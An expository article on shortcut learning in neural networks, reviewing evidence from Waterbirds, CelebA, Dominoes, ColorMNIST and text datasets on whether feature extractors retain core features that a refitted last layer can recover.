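# Core and shortcut features in neural networks: whether feature extractors keep both

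## What core and shortcut features are, and where a network stores and weighs them

Shortcut learning is a neural network's tendency to solve its training task using a cue that happens to accompany the right answer, while making little use of the property that makes the answer right. The usual test case is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures that a network must sort into waterbirds and landbirds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the bird, so a network can do well by detecting water or trees. A network that does this tends to misclassify a mallard in a bamboo forest.

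For this task, the bird is a core feature, meaning a property of the input that defines the label and still predicts it when conditions change. The background is a shortcut feature, which many papers call a "spurious feature". It predicts the label in the training data but not where the model must work. A network that misclassifies the mallard may never have learned what separates a mallard from a sparrow, or it may have learned this but given more weight to the trees. Much of the research on shortcut learning is an attempt to tell these two cases apart.

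Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds from two existing collections. They took photographs of birds with known species, counted seabirds (gulls, puffins, albatrosses) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes) as waterbirds, and counted everything else as a landbird. Then they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto an ocean or a lake, or onto a bamboo or broadleaf forest. A group is the set of all examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut feature, so Waterbirds has four:

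| Group | Training images | Validation images | Label the background suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | right |

The counts come from *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022). They fit the original description, which gives 4,795 training images and 56 waterbirds on land as the smallest group. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) attaches the same four counts to the wrong groups in its text, with waterbirds on water as the largest.

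The two large groups, where the background points to the right label, are the majority groups. The other two are the minority groups, and together they make up 240 images, or 5% of the training set. A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would score 95% on data with the training proportions, but 0% on both minority groups. Because average accuracy can hide such failures, researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy varies considerably between training recipes. With the same type of network, Izmailov and colleagues got 68.8% and Kirichenko and colleagues got 74.9%.

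### Three definitions

Researchers agree that the background is the shortcut in Waterbirds, but they define "shortcut" in at least three ways.

The traditional definition in statistics is causal. Izmailov and colleagues call a feature spurious if it predicts the label but has no causal relation to it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, draws the Waterbirds dataset as a causal graph. A bird's appearance and abilities influence where it lives and determine whether it counts as a waterbird. Habitat and label are correlated because they share these causes (confounders), although neither causes the other.

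This is clear enough for birds, but less so in medicine. In a chest X-ray of a patient with a collapsed lung, the disease produces the change in the lung that a radiologist looks for. It is also why a doctor has put in a chest drain, which shows up on the same X-ray and which networks trained on such images use as a shortcut. Both features are effects of the label, so the direction of causation does not separate them. Being a cause of the label is not enough to make a feature core either. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* considers a chain in which A causes B and B causes C, where A predicts C well until something else intervenes to set C.

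Some non-causal relations are also reliable. The moon's phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the brightness predicts the tide without affecting it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, use this example to show that a correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still be useful. They also reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition.

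A second definition is based on stability rather than causes. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) call a feature φ(x) of the input x core if the distribution of the label y given φ(x) is the same in the training and test environments, and spurious otherwise. In the Waterbirds training set, 1,057 of the 1,241 pictures with a water background (85%) show a waterbird, compared with 56 of the 3,554 pictures with a land background (under 2%). Sagawa and colleagues spread each kind of bird evenly over the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, so 22% of the validation pictures show a waterbird whether the background is water or land. Background is therefore spurious under this definition, while species is core because it determines the label in every split.

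Researchers can check by counting whether a feature meets the stability definition, but the answer depends on which two environments they compare. If the test pictures had the same 95% match as the training pictures, the background would count as a core feature. No feature is stable across every conceivable environment, so researchers have to choose which environments matter. Bell and Wang found that they rarely say which they have in mind.

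The third definition depends on what the designer wants. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gathered many separate observations under the name "shortcut learning", defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. Geirhos and colleagues contrast it with the "intended solution", which they concede is "in the eye of the beholder". Their toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are smaller, are always at the top left or bottom right. A network can therefore classify these pictures, and test pictures made in the same way, by shape, by the number of white pixels or by position. The simple network they trained used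 position, and its accuracy fell to chance once they controlled for it. People would normally use shape, but nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right choice.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formally defines the same idea. A correlation is spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The definition therefore depends on which features count as relevant. Bell and Wang argue that this is how the field works in practice: researchers object to a correlation because it does not generalise (44% of the papers), because it is irrelevant to the task (36%), because it does harm (28%) or because a human would not use it (18%), and these are all judgements about what a model is for.

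On Waterbirds the definitions agree because the experimenters labeled the pictures by species, made the backgrounds unrelated to species at test time and wanted a bird classifier. If the task is instead to name the place, the background becomes the core feature and the bird becomes the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this version with the same pictures. A network trained on the usual data, where bird and place match 95% of the time, reached 77.4% accuracy on its worst group, compared with 93.2% for a network trained on pictures where the two were unrelated. Relying on the bird now caused errors, much as relying on the background does in the original task. Whether a feature is core or a shortcut therefore depends on the task, and a network that stores both may already have the feature its next user needs.

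Not every shortcut needs to be removed. In the chest X-ray data that Izmailov and colleagues used, no healthy patient has a drain, as far as they know. Networks that use the drain as a cue do much worse on X-rays without one, but the cue does not necessarily hurt accuracy on the other groups. The researchers therefore did not try to stop the network from using the drain. They aimed for a network that also did well on X-rays without one.

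Some shortcuts come from correlations that exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so even a representative set of photographs would contain that shortcut. Other correlations arise only from how people collected the data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so collecting more data from the same hospitals would not have helped.

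### The two parts of a network

To see where a shortcut does its damage, it helps to split a classifier in two. The feature extractor, e, consists of all the layers before the last one. It turns an input x into a list of numbers, e(x), called the representation. In ResNet-50, the image network behind the Waterbirds results above, the list has 2,048 entries. The last layer multiplies each entry by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

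score(x) = w·e(x) + b

With two classes, a positive score can mean "waterbird" and a negative score "landbird". With more classes, each class has its own weights, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. All the complicated processing, from pixels to something like the shape of a bill or the texture of open water, takes place in e, and the last layer can only compute a weighted sum of e's outputs.

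Standard training, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), fits both parts together by searching for the e, w and b that minimise the average loss over the training examples. The loss measures how far a score is from the right answer. The average does not take groups into account, and the 56 waterbirds on land supply just over 1% of its terms. The network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy on test pictures still got every training picture right, in all four groups, so it fitted the rare pictures in some way that did not carry over to new ones.

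Because the last layer is so simple, researchers can also use a layer like it to measure what the feature extractor keeps. They freeze the feature extractor of a trained network and fit a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict some feature from e(x). If the probe predicts the bird type well on new pictures, then e(x) contains information about the bird type that a linear classifier can use.

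On pictures with the usual 95% match, a probe could score 95% by using only the background. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore fit the probe on group-balanced data, which have equally many examples of each group, and report its worst-group accuracy, which they call decoded accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues fit a probe for the shortcut feature in the same way to measure how readable the background is. A probe for the core feature is also a working classifier, and keeping it as the network's new last layer is a repair known as deep feature reweighting.

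### Three questions about a feature

A statement such as "the network has learned the background" can mean several things. It helps to separate three questions, because their answers can be very different for the same network.

A linear probe tests whether a feature can be read from the representation, but a good score does not prove that training put the feature there. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that a very simple feature could be read with at least 98% accuracy from an untrained network. A probe result is therefore more informative when compared with a baseline, such as the same probe's score on the network before training.

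Another is how much of the representation the feature takes up. To measure this, Lampinen and colleagues run the regression in the opposite direction, predicting the representation from the feature's value, and take the proportion of the representation's variance that the feature accounts for (the R² of the regression). In one experiment, they trained a small network on strings of 32 binary inputs to report two features at once. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network learned to report both without error on new strings, so both were readable and in use, yet the easy feature took up far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the strings fell into two clusters by the easy feature, and the hard feature was barely visible. Someone who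 judged the network by that plot would wrongly conclude that it had learned only the easy feature.

The direct way to test whether the output depends on a feature is to change that feature, keep the other fixed and measure how the score changes, for example by moving the same bird from a lake to a forest. Worst-group accuracy is a rougher version of this test, since dependence on the background produces errors in the minority groups. Probes and variance measurements can't show whether the output depends on a feature, because neither uses the weights w.

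The answers can differ even when a representation has only two entries, the core feature c and the shortcut feature s. Each is +1 or −1, and the correct label is the sign of c. Suppose training produces the weights (1, 2) and a bias of b = 0, so the score is c + 2s.

| Group | c | s | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with weights (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive class, majority | +1 | +1 | 3 | 2 |
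| Positive class, minority | +1 | −1 | −1 (wrong) | 2 |
| Negative class, minority | −1 | +1 | 1 (wrong) | −2 |
| Negative class, majority | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 |

With weights (1, 2), the classifier gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong. In Waterbirds proportions, that means 95% average accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy. But the representation still contains c exactly, so a linear probe could recover it without error. Changing the weights to (2, 0) makes the classifier correct on all four groups without changing the feature extractor. Weights of (2, 1) also get all four groups right, even though the classifier still uses the shortcut, because c now outweighs s.

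A feature's share of the representation is also separate from its effect on the scores and from whether a probe can recover it. If the second entry becomes 10s and the weights become (1, 0.2), the scores and errors stay the same. On group-balanced data, however, c accounts for about 1% of the variance (1 part in 101), down from half. A probe can still recover c perfectly, and weights of (1, 0) still repair the classifier. In a real network, with noise in every entry and limited examples for fitting the last layer, a feature with so small a share would be harder to recover.

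Now suppose the feature extractor had produced only s. A minority example of the positive class and a majority example of the negative class would both have the representation −1. Identical representations get the same score whatever the weights are, so the network would misclassify at least one of the two groups.

A representation can also determine c without the last layer being able to recover it. If the two entries are s and the product c × s, multiplying them gives c, but the last layer cannot multiply its inputs, and no weighted sum of them separates the classes. A linear probe therefore fails even though the information is present. In this literature, "readable" nearly always means readable by a weighted sum, which is the right standard for finding out what a new last layer could do.

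### Two explanations for the same failure

A network with low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds could be like the classifier with weights (1, 2) or like the one that has only s, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, wrote that such a network has either learned the wrong features or learned good ones but failed to find the linear predictor on top of them that generalises best. They noted that many proposed remedies assume the whole network is at fault, and that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested this assumption directly.

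They tested this by freezing the feature extractor after standard training, fitting a new last layer with data from the environment where the model must work, and comparing the result with an entire network trained with access to the same data. In most of their experiments the new last layer nearly caught up with the fully trained network, which suggests that the fault lay in the weights the original last layer assigned to the features. If the features themselves had been at fault, the new last layer should have remained well behind. Kirichenko and colleagues reached the same view for spurious correlations. But the last layer's weights cannot be the problem in every network. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) argues that standard training learns some useful features poorly, that later training for robustness can hardly make up for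 this, and that the features then limit what any such method can achieve.

The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. If the network has the core feature but underweights it, the repair is to refit a few thousand weights. Kirichenko and colleagues did this for Waterbirds with roughly 500 group-balanced pictures. If the core feature is missing, refitting won't help, and one has to change the feature extractor by using different training data, a different training method or a different starting point.

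Many real cases probably lie between the two. In the mathematical model of Ye and colleagues, standard training produces features that mix core and shortcut. When the core part of the mixture is small, a new last layer has to scale up the whole mixture to use the core part. This also scales up the shortcut part, which is only noise in the new environment.

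## Evidence that standard training keeps both kinds of feature

If a network that misclassifies waterbirds on land has learned only the background, it should also fail on images with no background. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of several versions of the Waterbirds training set, then evaluated every network on ordinary pictures and on the same birds pasted onto plain grey. Like most researchers who use Waterbirds, they started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

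| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy on ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy on birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background unrelated | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Bird and background match in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Bird and background always match | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any pictures of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. It misclassifies most of its worst group on ordinary test pictures, but when the background is removed, it classifies birds about as well as a network for which the background was never a useful cue. The two-entry classifier with score c + 2s would behave the same way, because when s is zero the score is c and every answer is right.

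Kirichenko and colleagues computed the Waterbirds network's score for each bird alone, each background alone and the combined picture, and found that the first two scores sum to roughly the third. The bird therefore contributes to the output even in pictures the network misclassifies, but the background contributes more.

The network in the last row of the table was trained only on birds on grey backgrounds, so it could not learn that water goes with waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary pictures was still only 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained on the usual 95% data. Unfamiliar scenery can probably lower worst-group accuracy too, so a low score does not prove that a network learned the shortcut from its training data.

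The same thing happens in the reversed task, with the place as the label and the bird as the shortcut. A network trained on pictures where the two always matched scored 36.1% on its worst group, but 92.7% once the researchers removed the birds. When the two matched 95% of the time, removing the birds raised the score from 77.4% to 93.1%. A network trained and tested on places without birds scored 92.4%. So the result doesn't depend on the background being the shortcut. In both versions of the task, the network could recognise the feature that defined the label, but the other feature interfered.

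### A simple digit above a harder picture

Birds and landscapes are both complicated, so a tougher test uses a shortcut so simple that a network has little need to learn anything else. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built such a test in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by stacking a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection on top of a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Every picture in one class showed a zero above a car, and every picture in the other showed a one above a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label, and four standard image networks all reached 100% accuracy.

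To find out which half the networks used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test picture with the same half of another picture drawn at random. The networks did no better than guessing when the digits were shuffled, but shuffling the photographs did not change their performance and left the distribution of their scores practically the same. The networks could have learned from the photographs, since one trained on them alone reached 95.4%. Shah and colleagues call this preference for the simplest available cue "simplicity bias" and describe it as extreme because the photographs had no effect on the networks' outputs.

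They also ran the test on artificial data, where they could define simplicity exactly, as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using one input. A single threshold is the simplest case. An input on which the classes alternate in five bands needs four pieces. When they gave a network one simple input and 249 complex ones, each perfectly predictive, it used only the simple one.

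The networks preferred the simple input even when this lowered their accuracy. In another dataset, the simple input carried no information for one example in ten, so it could predict the label with at most 95% accuracy. Every complex input predicted the label perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple input and scored about 95% on new data. Without that input, the same networks reached 100%.

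Shah and colleagues proved that a network with a single hidden layer can learn a simple feature while barely beginning to learn a more complex one, even when the layer is very wide. In their setup, only the weights of the k hidden units are trained. The first of the network's d inputs equals the label (+1 or −1). The second is 0 for one class and randomly +1 or −1 for the other, so no single threshold separates the classes. The rest are noise. After a few steps of training, each hidden unit's weight on the first input has a size of about 2/√k. Its weight on the second is smaller by a factor of roughly √d and has hardly moved from its random starting value. The hidden layer is this network's feature extractor, so the extractor itself has barely begun to learn the complex feature, and the problem is not that the last layer gives that feature too little weight.

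The features in these datasets are unusually easy to separate. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work relied on such semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They aimed to provide one for networks with one hidden layer and to show that these networks have a simplicity bias.

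The shuffling test on stacked pictures measures only what affects the output, so a photograph with no effect on the score could still be readable from the representation. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore returned to these stacked pictures, known as Dominoes, and fitted linear probes. The top half was always a zero or a one. The bottom half differed across three datasets, showing a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The label followed the bottom half, and the top half agreed with it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training pictures. This time the network, a ResNet-20, started from random weights instead of pretrained ones.

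At 100%, the networks again used only the digit on top, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. Blacking out the top half, as one might remove the background from a bird picture, is not a reliable test here because a network may treat the empty half as a one, which has fewer white pixels than a zero. Kirichenko and colleagues relied on decoded accuracy instead.

When the halves matched in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, decoded accuracy on all three datasets came close to that of a network trained and tested on the bottom halves alone. When the halves always matched, decoded accuracy stayed high for the sevens and nines and for the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks.

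High decoded accuracy could be misleading, however. The probe is trained on pictures in which only the bottom half predicts the label, so it might tell coats from dresses using features that developed for some other purpose. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues trained feature extractors on the top digits alone and then fitted a last layer to the complete pictures in the usual way. Nothing in these extractors' training encouraged them to represent the bottom half.

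| Bottom half | Worst-group accuracy with an extractor trained only on zeros and ones |
|---|---|
| Seven or nine | 92.5% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% |
| Car or truck | 61.4% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Features learned for telling a zero from a one can also tell a coat from a dress with more than 90% accuracy, presumably because strokes and outlines are useful for both tasks. Only a decoded accuracy above these figures is evidence that the network learned something about the harder half.

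All three datasets pass this stricter test when the match is 95% or 99%. When the match is perfect, only the sevens and nines pass, scoring 99% compared with 92% in the control. The clothes and the vehicles score about the same as in the control. The core feature was readable for the clothes, but there is no sign that training on them made it so, and it was barely readable for the vehicles.

When the halves always match, nothing in the training data shows that the bottom half is the right answer, and a network can solve the task by reading only the digit. A few mismatched pictures change this, because reading only the digit then leaves some training loss.

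### Coloured digits

On ColorMNIST, decoded accuracy falls as the correlation between colour and class gets stronger. The task is to sort handwritten digits into five classes (zero or one, two or three, and so on), and each class has a colour that appears in a chosen share of its training pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network at several correlation strengths, then fitted a new last layer on digits with random colours.

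| Share of training digits with their class's colour | Worst-group accuracy after standard training | After fitting a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5% | – |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

When colour and digit are up to 95% correlated, the digit's shape can be read from the network's features almost as well as with no correlation, even though the network's own accuracy on its worst group drops by more than half. At 100% correlation, the network gets its worst group entirely wrong, but a classifier using its features still reaches 77.3% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among five classes. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the results on this dataset as close to optimal. That description fits the weaker correlations, but 77.3% is 17 points below the 94.5% that the network reaches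 when colour is uninformative.

This result also has no control like the one for Dominoes. Even a network that has only learned to detect colours must process the coloured strokes, and some of the 77.3% may come from that.

### How much comes from pretraining

Pretraining raises a similar doubt about Waterbirds. ImageNet contains many photographs of birds, so a network may be able to recognise them before it is trained on Waterbirds. In that case, the tests on grey backgrounds would provide little evidence about what standard training learns when a shortcut is available.

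Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where a network must classify celebrity portraits as blond or not blond. Gender is the shortcut in CelebA because 94% of the blond people are women, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show a blond man. The researchers compared three feature extractors, fitting a new last layer to each on held-out pictures with equal numbers from each group.

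| Feature extractor | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Trained on the dataset only, from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |

The objection is largely right for Waterbirds. An extractor never trained on Waterbirds comes within about four points of one that was, while an extractor trained only on Waterbirds does only slightly better than random guessing. The 4,795 training images are probably too few to learn bird features from scratch. Izmailov and colleagues obtained 88.2% with ImageNet features alone and warn against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features. The Waterbirds results show that training with a strong shortcut leaves an existing core feature intact, but they are weak evidence that such training creates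 one.

CelebA gives the opposite result. Standard training without pretraining produced a network with 39.8% worst-group accuracy, and a new last layer raised this to 85.0%. So the network had learned to recognise blond hair even though gender was a useful cue in the training pictures, but its original last layer gave hair colour too little weight.

Gender is a weaker shortcut in CelebA than it looks, though. By Izmailov and colleagues' counts, about 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set are blond. Most people of either gender are not blond, so a classifier that used only gender could do no better than to answer "not blond" every time, which would be right for 85% of the pictures. The networks scored above 95% on average, which required them to use hair colour. CelebA is therefore good evidence that networks learn the core feature when the shortcut leaves much of the task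 unsolved, but it is weaker evidence about cases like Waterbirds, where the shortcut alone gives 95% accuracy.

Izmailov and colleagues found that training on the dataset also matters for text, but isn't enough without pretraining. They used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a shortcut for contradiction. BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, had a decoded accuracy of 37.4% before training on MultiNLI, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and 73.8% afterwards. A BERT model trained on MultiNLI from random weights reached only 45.4%.

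They found similar results with chest X-rays and satellite photographs, which look little like anything in ImageNet. In every network they tried, the core feature was easier to read out after training on either kind of image.

The group-balanced pictures used to fit the last layer contain some information about the core feature, especially in CelebA, but they cannot replace the features the network had already learned. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a whole network from scratch on only those pictures. It scored 35.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 77.8% on the worst group of CelebA, compared with 93.1% and 88.3% when they refitted only the last layer of a network trained on the full dataset.

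### Training without minority groups

In the usual datasets, a few minority examples may lead the network to learn the core feature, as the one mismatched picture in every hundred did in Dominoes. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the data used to train the feature extractor and put them back only to fit the new last layer. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, in which the shortcut is the mention of groups such as women or Muslims.

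| Dataset | Extractor trained without minority groups: original last layer | Extractor trained without minority groups: new last layer | Extractor trained with all groups: new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9% | 89.9% | 90.2% |
| CelebA | 21.7% | 89.0% | 80.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 73.0% | 71.5% |
| CivilComments | 8.4% | 66.5% | 58.0% |

All figures are worst-group accuracies. The 31.9% differs from the 38.4% in the grey-background experiment because the researchers used different training settings in that experiment. In both columns with a new last layer, they fitted that layer to a group-balanced part of the training set.

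Leaving the minority groups out of the extractor's training did little harm to the features, and on three of the four datasets it improved the final classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the improvement to the last layer. An extractor that has already trained on the minority examples represents them differently from new examples of the same kind, so a last layer fitted to them transfers poorly to new ones.

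The four results vary in strength as evidence that networks learn core features without counterexamples in the training data. The 89.9% on Waterbirds is only about a point above what ImageNet features achieve without training on the dataset. In CelebA, the researchers removed only the blond men, so the network still had to tell blond women from other women, which it could not do using gender.

CivilComments is the most demanding case because the shortcut predicted the label perfectly in the reduced training set, where every toxic comment mentioned one of the listed groups and no non-toxic comment did. The network's worst-group accuracy fell to 8.4%, well below chance, but fitting a new last layer raised it to 66.5%. An extractor trained on all groups, with its last layer fitted to held-out comments, reached 70.1%, so the extractor trained on the reduced set had kept most of the information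 a classifier could use. Some of that information probably came from BERT's pretraining, but Kirichenko and colleagues tested pretrained features by themselves only on the two image datasets.

### Comparing the features from standard training and group DRO

If standard training already produces usable core features, methods designed to resist shortcuts may succeed for reasons other than better features. The best known of these methods, group DRO, uses group labels to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. It trains the whole network, so high worst-group accuracy could come from the feature extractor, the last layer or both.

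To compare the feature extractors separately from the last layers, Izmailov and colleagues trained networks by standard training and by group DRO and recorded their worst-group accuracy. For group DRO, they chose the point in training at which worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest. They then replaced each network's last layer with a new one, fitted by the same procedure on the same group-balanced held-out data. The table gives their results on five datasets, including FMOW, which contains satellite photographs grouped by region of the world.

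| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | Standard training, new last layer | Group DRO, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 90% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 90.6% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 33.1% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 80.4% | 78.8% | 77.3% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO starts almost 22 points ahead of standard training, but the lead disappears when both networks get a last layer fitted in the same way. The features are then the only remaining difference, so a lead that came from better bird features should have survived. The new last layer adds 22 points to the network from standard training and nothing to the one from group DRO, which suggests that group DRO's original last layer already weighted the features almost as well as possible.

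Waterbirds alone is not enough evidence, because pretrained features do so well there that training has little room to improve on them. CelebA is a better test because training on it adds 15 points to what ImageNet features provide. With new last layers, group DRO's lead over standard training shrinks from 46.6 points to 1.7 on CelebA and from 6.0 to 0.7 on MultiNLI. On CivilComments, the new last layer makes the group DRO network worse, so it is fairer to compare that network's original 80.4% with the 78.8% from standard training, a gap of 1.6 points.

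Group DRO's features may therefore be slightly better, but nearly all of its gain comes from the last layer. FMOW is less informative because group DRO hardly helped there, and because part of the gain from the new last layer comes from fitting it to photographs from the same years as the test set, all later than the training photographs.

Group DRO can also lose its advantage if training continues too long. By the end of training, Izmailov and colleagues' networks had fallen to 68.5% on Waterbirds and 66.3% on CelebA, but with new last layers they scored 88.2% and 90.4%. The core features could still be read from the networks, but the original last layer had come to rely more on the shortcut.

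Much of the variation in worst-group accuracy between recipes for standard training comes from the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds under eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%. After they fitted new last layers, it ranged from 88.0% to 93.1%, and the network that had scored 76.5% was now below several that had scored lower than it before. A network's worst-group accuracy before refitting is therefore a poor measure of how well it represents the core feature.

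### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet networks

Each dataset discussed so far has one known shortcut, which in most cases the experimenters inserted or selected. Ordinary photographs contain many weaker shortcuts, and Kirichenko and colleagues studied two that affect networks trained on ImageNet.

The first is again the background. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, froze its feature extractor and fitted a new last layer to sort ordinary photographs into nine broad classes. This classifier was right about 92% of the time when an object appeared on plain black and 86% when it appeared on the background of another photograph. As with the birds, the feature extractor had kept features for the object, but a misleading background interfered with them.

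Next, they fitted only the last layer to photographs with randomly exchanged backgrounds. The share of predictions that stayed the same when they changed the background rose from 87.5% to 92.4%. On photographs with exchanged backgrounds, the share of predictions that matched the background's class instead of the object's fell from 14.8% to 11.2%. Both are real improvements, but about three quarters of those errors remained.

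The other shortcut is texture. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and others made a set of pictures in which shape and texture point to different classes, such as the outline of one animal filled with the skin of another. A network's shape bias is the share of these pictures that it classifies by shape. People mostly go by shape, while ImageNet networks mostly go by texture. Geirhos and his coauthors also made a stylised version of ImageNet, which keeps the shapes but replaces the original textures with a painting-like style. Kirichenko and colleagues refit the last layer of an ordinary ImageNet network on the stylised pictures and compared the result with networks trained entirely on them.

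| Network | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Same features, last layer refitted on stylised pictures | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Same features, last layer refitted on both sets | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network trained on stylised pictures | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Whole network trained on both sets | 34.7% | 74.6% |

Refitting the last layer on stylised pictures raised shape bias by 12.6 points, so ImageNet training must have kept some information about shape that the original last layer underused. But training the whole network on the same pictures raised shape bias by 60 points. If shape had been as easy to read from the features as the birds were in Waterbirds, refitting the last layer should have come much closer to that gain. Refitting also lowered accuracy by almost 11 points on ordinary photographs, where texture is often a good guide to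 the class.

When the training data include both sets, refitting the last layer gives a shape bias of 30.6%, similar to the 34.7% of the fully trained network. A network can also have good shape features despite a low shape bias. Kirichenko and colleagues point to a network that Geirhos and his coauthors trained on both sets and then on ImageNet alone. Its shape bias is 20.5%, slightly lower than that of an ordinary ImageNet network, yet it is better at outlining objects in a picture, a task for which shape should matter. They take this as a sign that its features capture shape well even though its last layer favours texture.

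### Unseen domains and later confirmations

Independent evidence comes from domain generalisation, where a network trains on several kinds of data and is tested on a kind it has not seen. For example, it might learn to recognise objects in photographs and paintings, then be tested on sketches. There is usually no single identified shortcut. Any feature that works for photographs and paintings but not for sketches can cause errors.

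In this setting, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a new last layer performed nearly as well as a fully trained network. They call their procedure "cheating" because the task normally forbids using examples from the unseen domain. With access to those examples, the new last layer beat the best existing methods by around 10 to 15 points, though on a few domains it fell about 5 points short of the fully trained network.

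Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested features that had only been pretrained. A last layer fitted to those features did not reliably do well, even with the same access to the unseen domain. The useful features therefore came from training on the other domains, so pretraining does not weaken this result as it does the Waterbirds result. Rosenfeld and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues worked independently at about the same time and used different datasets, which makes their agreement more convincing.

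Experiments by Rosenfeld and colleagues also support the view that group DRO and similar methods help mainly by finding a better linear classifier. In an earlier comparison on one large benchmark, whole networks trained with group DRO or another robust training method did worse than networks trained the standard way, by 5 to 10 points on some domains. When Rosenfeld and colleagues used these methods only to fit the last layer on frozen features, both generally matched or beat standard training. They suggest that applying the methods to a whole network may produce worse features or simply be harder to optimise.

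Two later studies cited by Kirichenko and colleagues also found that refitting the last layer works. In 2022, Yoonho Lee and others compared retraining different groups of layers and found that retraining the last layer was very effective against spurious correlations, while retraining other layers worked better for other kinds of change in the data. In 2023, Yuzhe Yang and others compared many robust training methods on benchmarks where the shortcut was unknown during training, and deep feature reweighting had the best average performance.

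## When core features are suppressed or never learned

The core feature cannot always be decoded from a network after standard training. When the two halves of the Dominoes pictures always matched, training did not measurably improve a network's ability to tell cars from trucks. Networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights did little better than guessing, even with a new last layer. Such failures could come from too little data, a feature that is too hard to learn, or competition with an easier feature. To separate these causes, researchers build datasets in which they control how well each feature predicts the label and how hard it is to extract.

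### Two features that predict the label equally well

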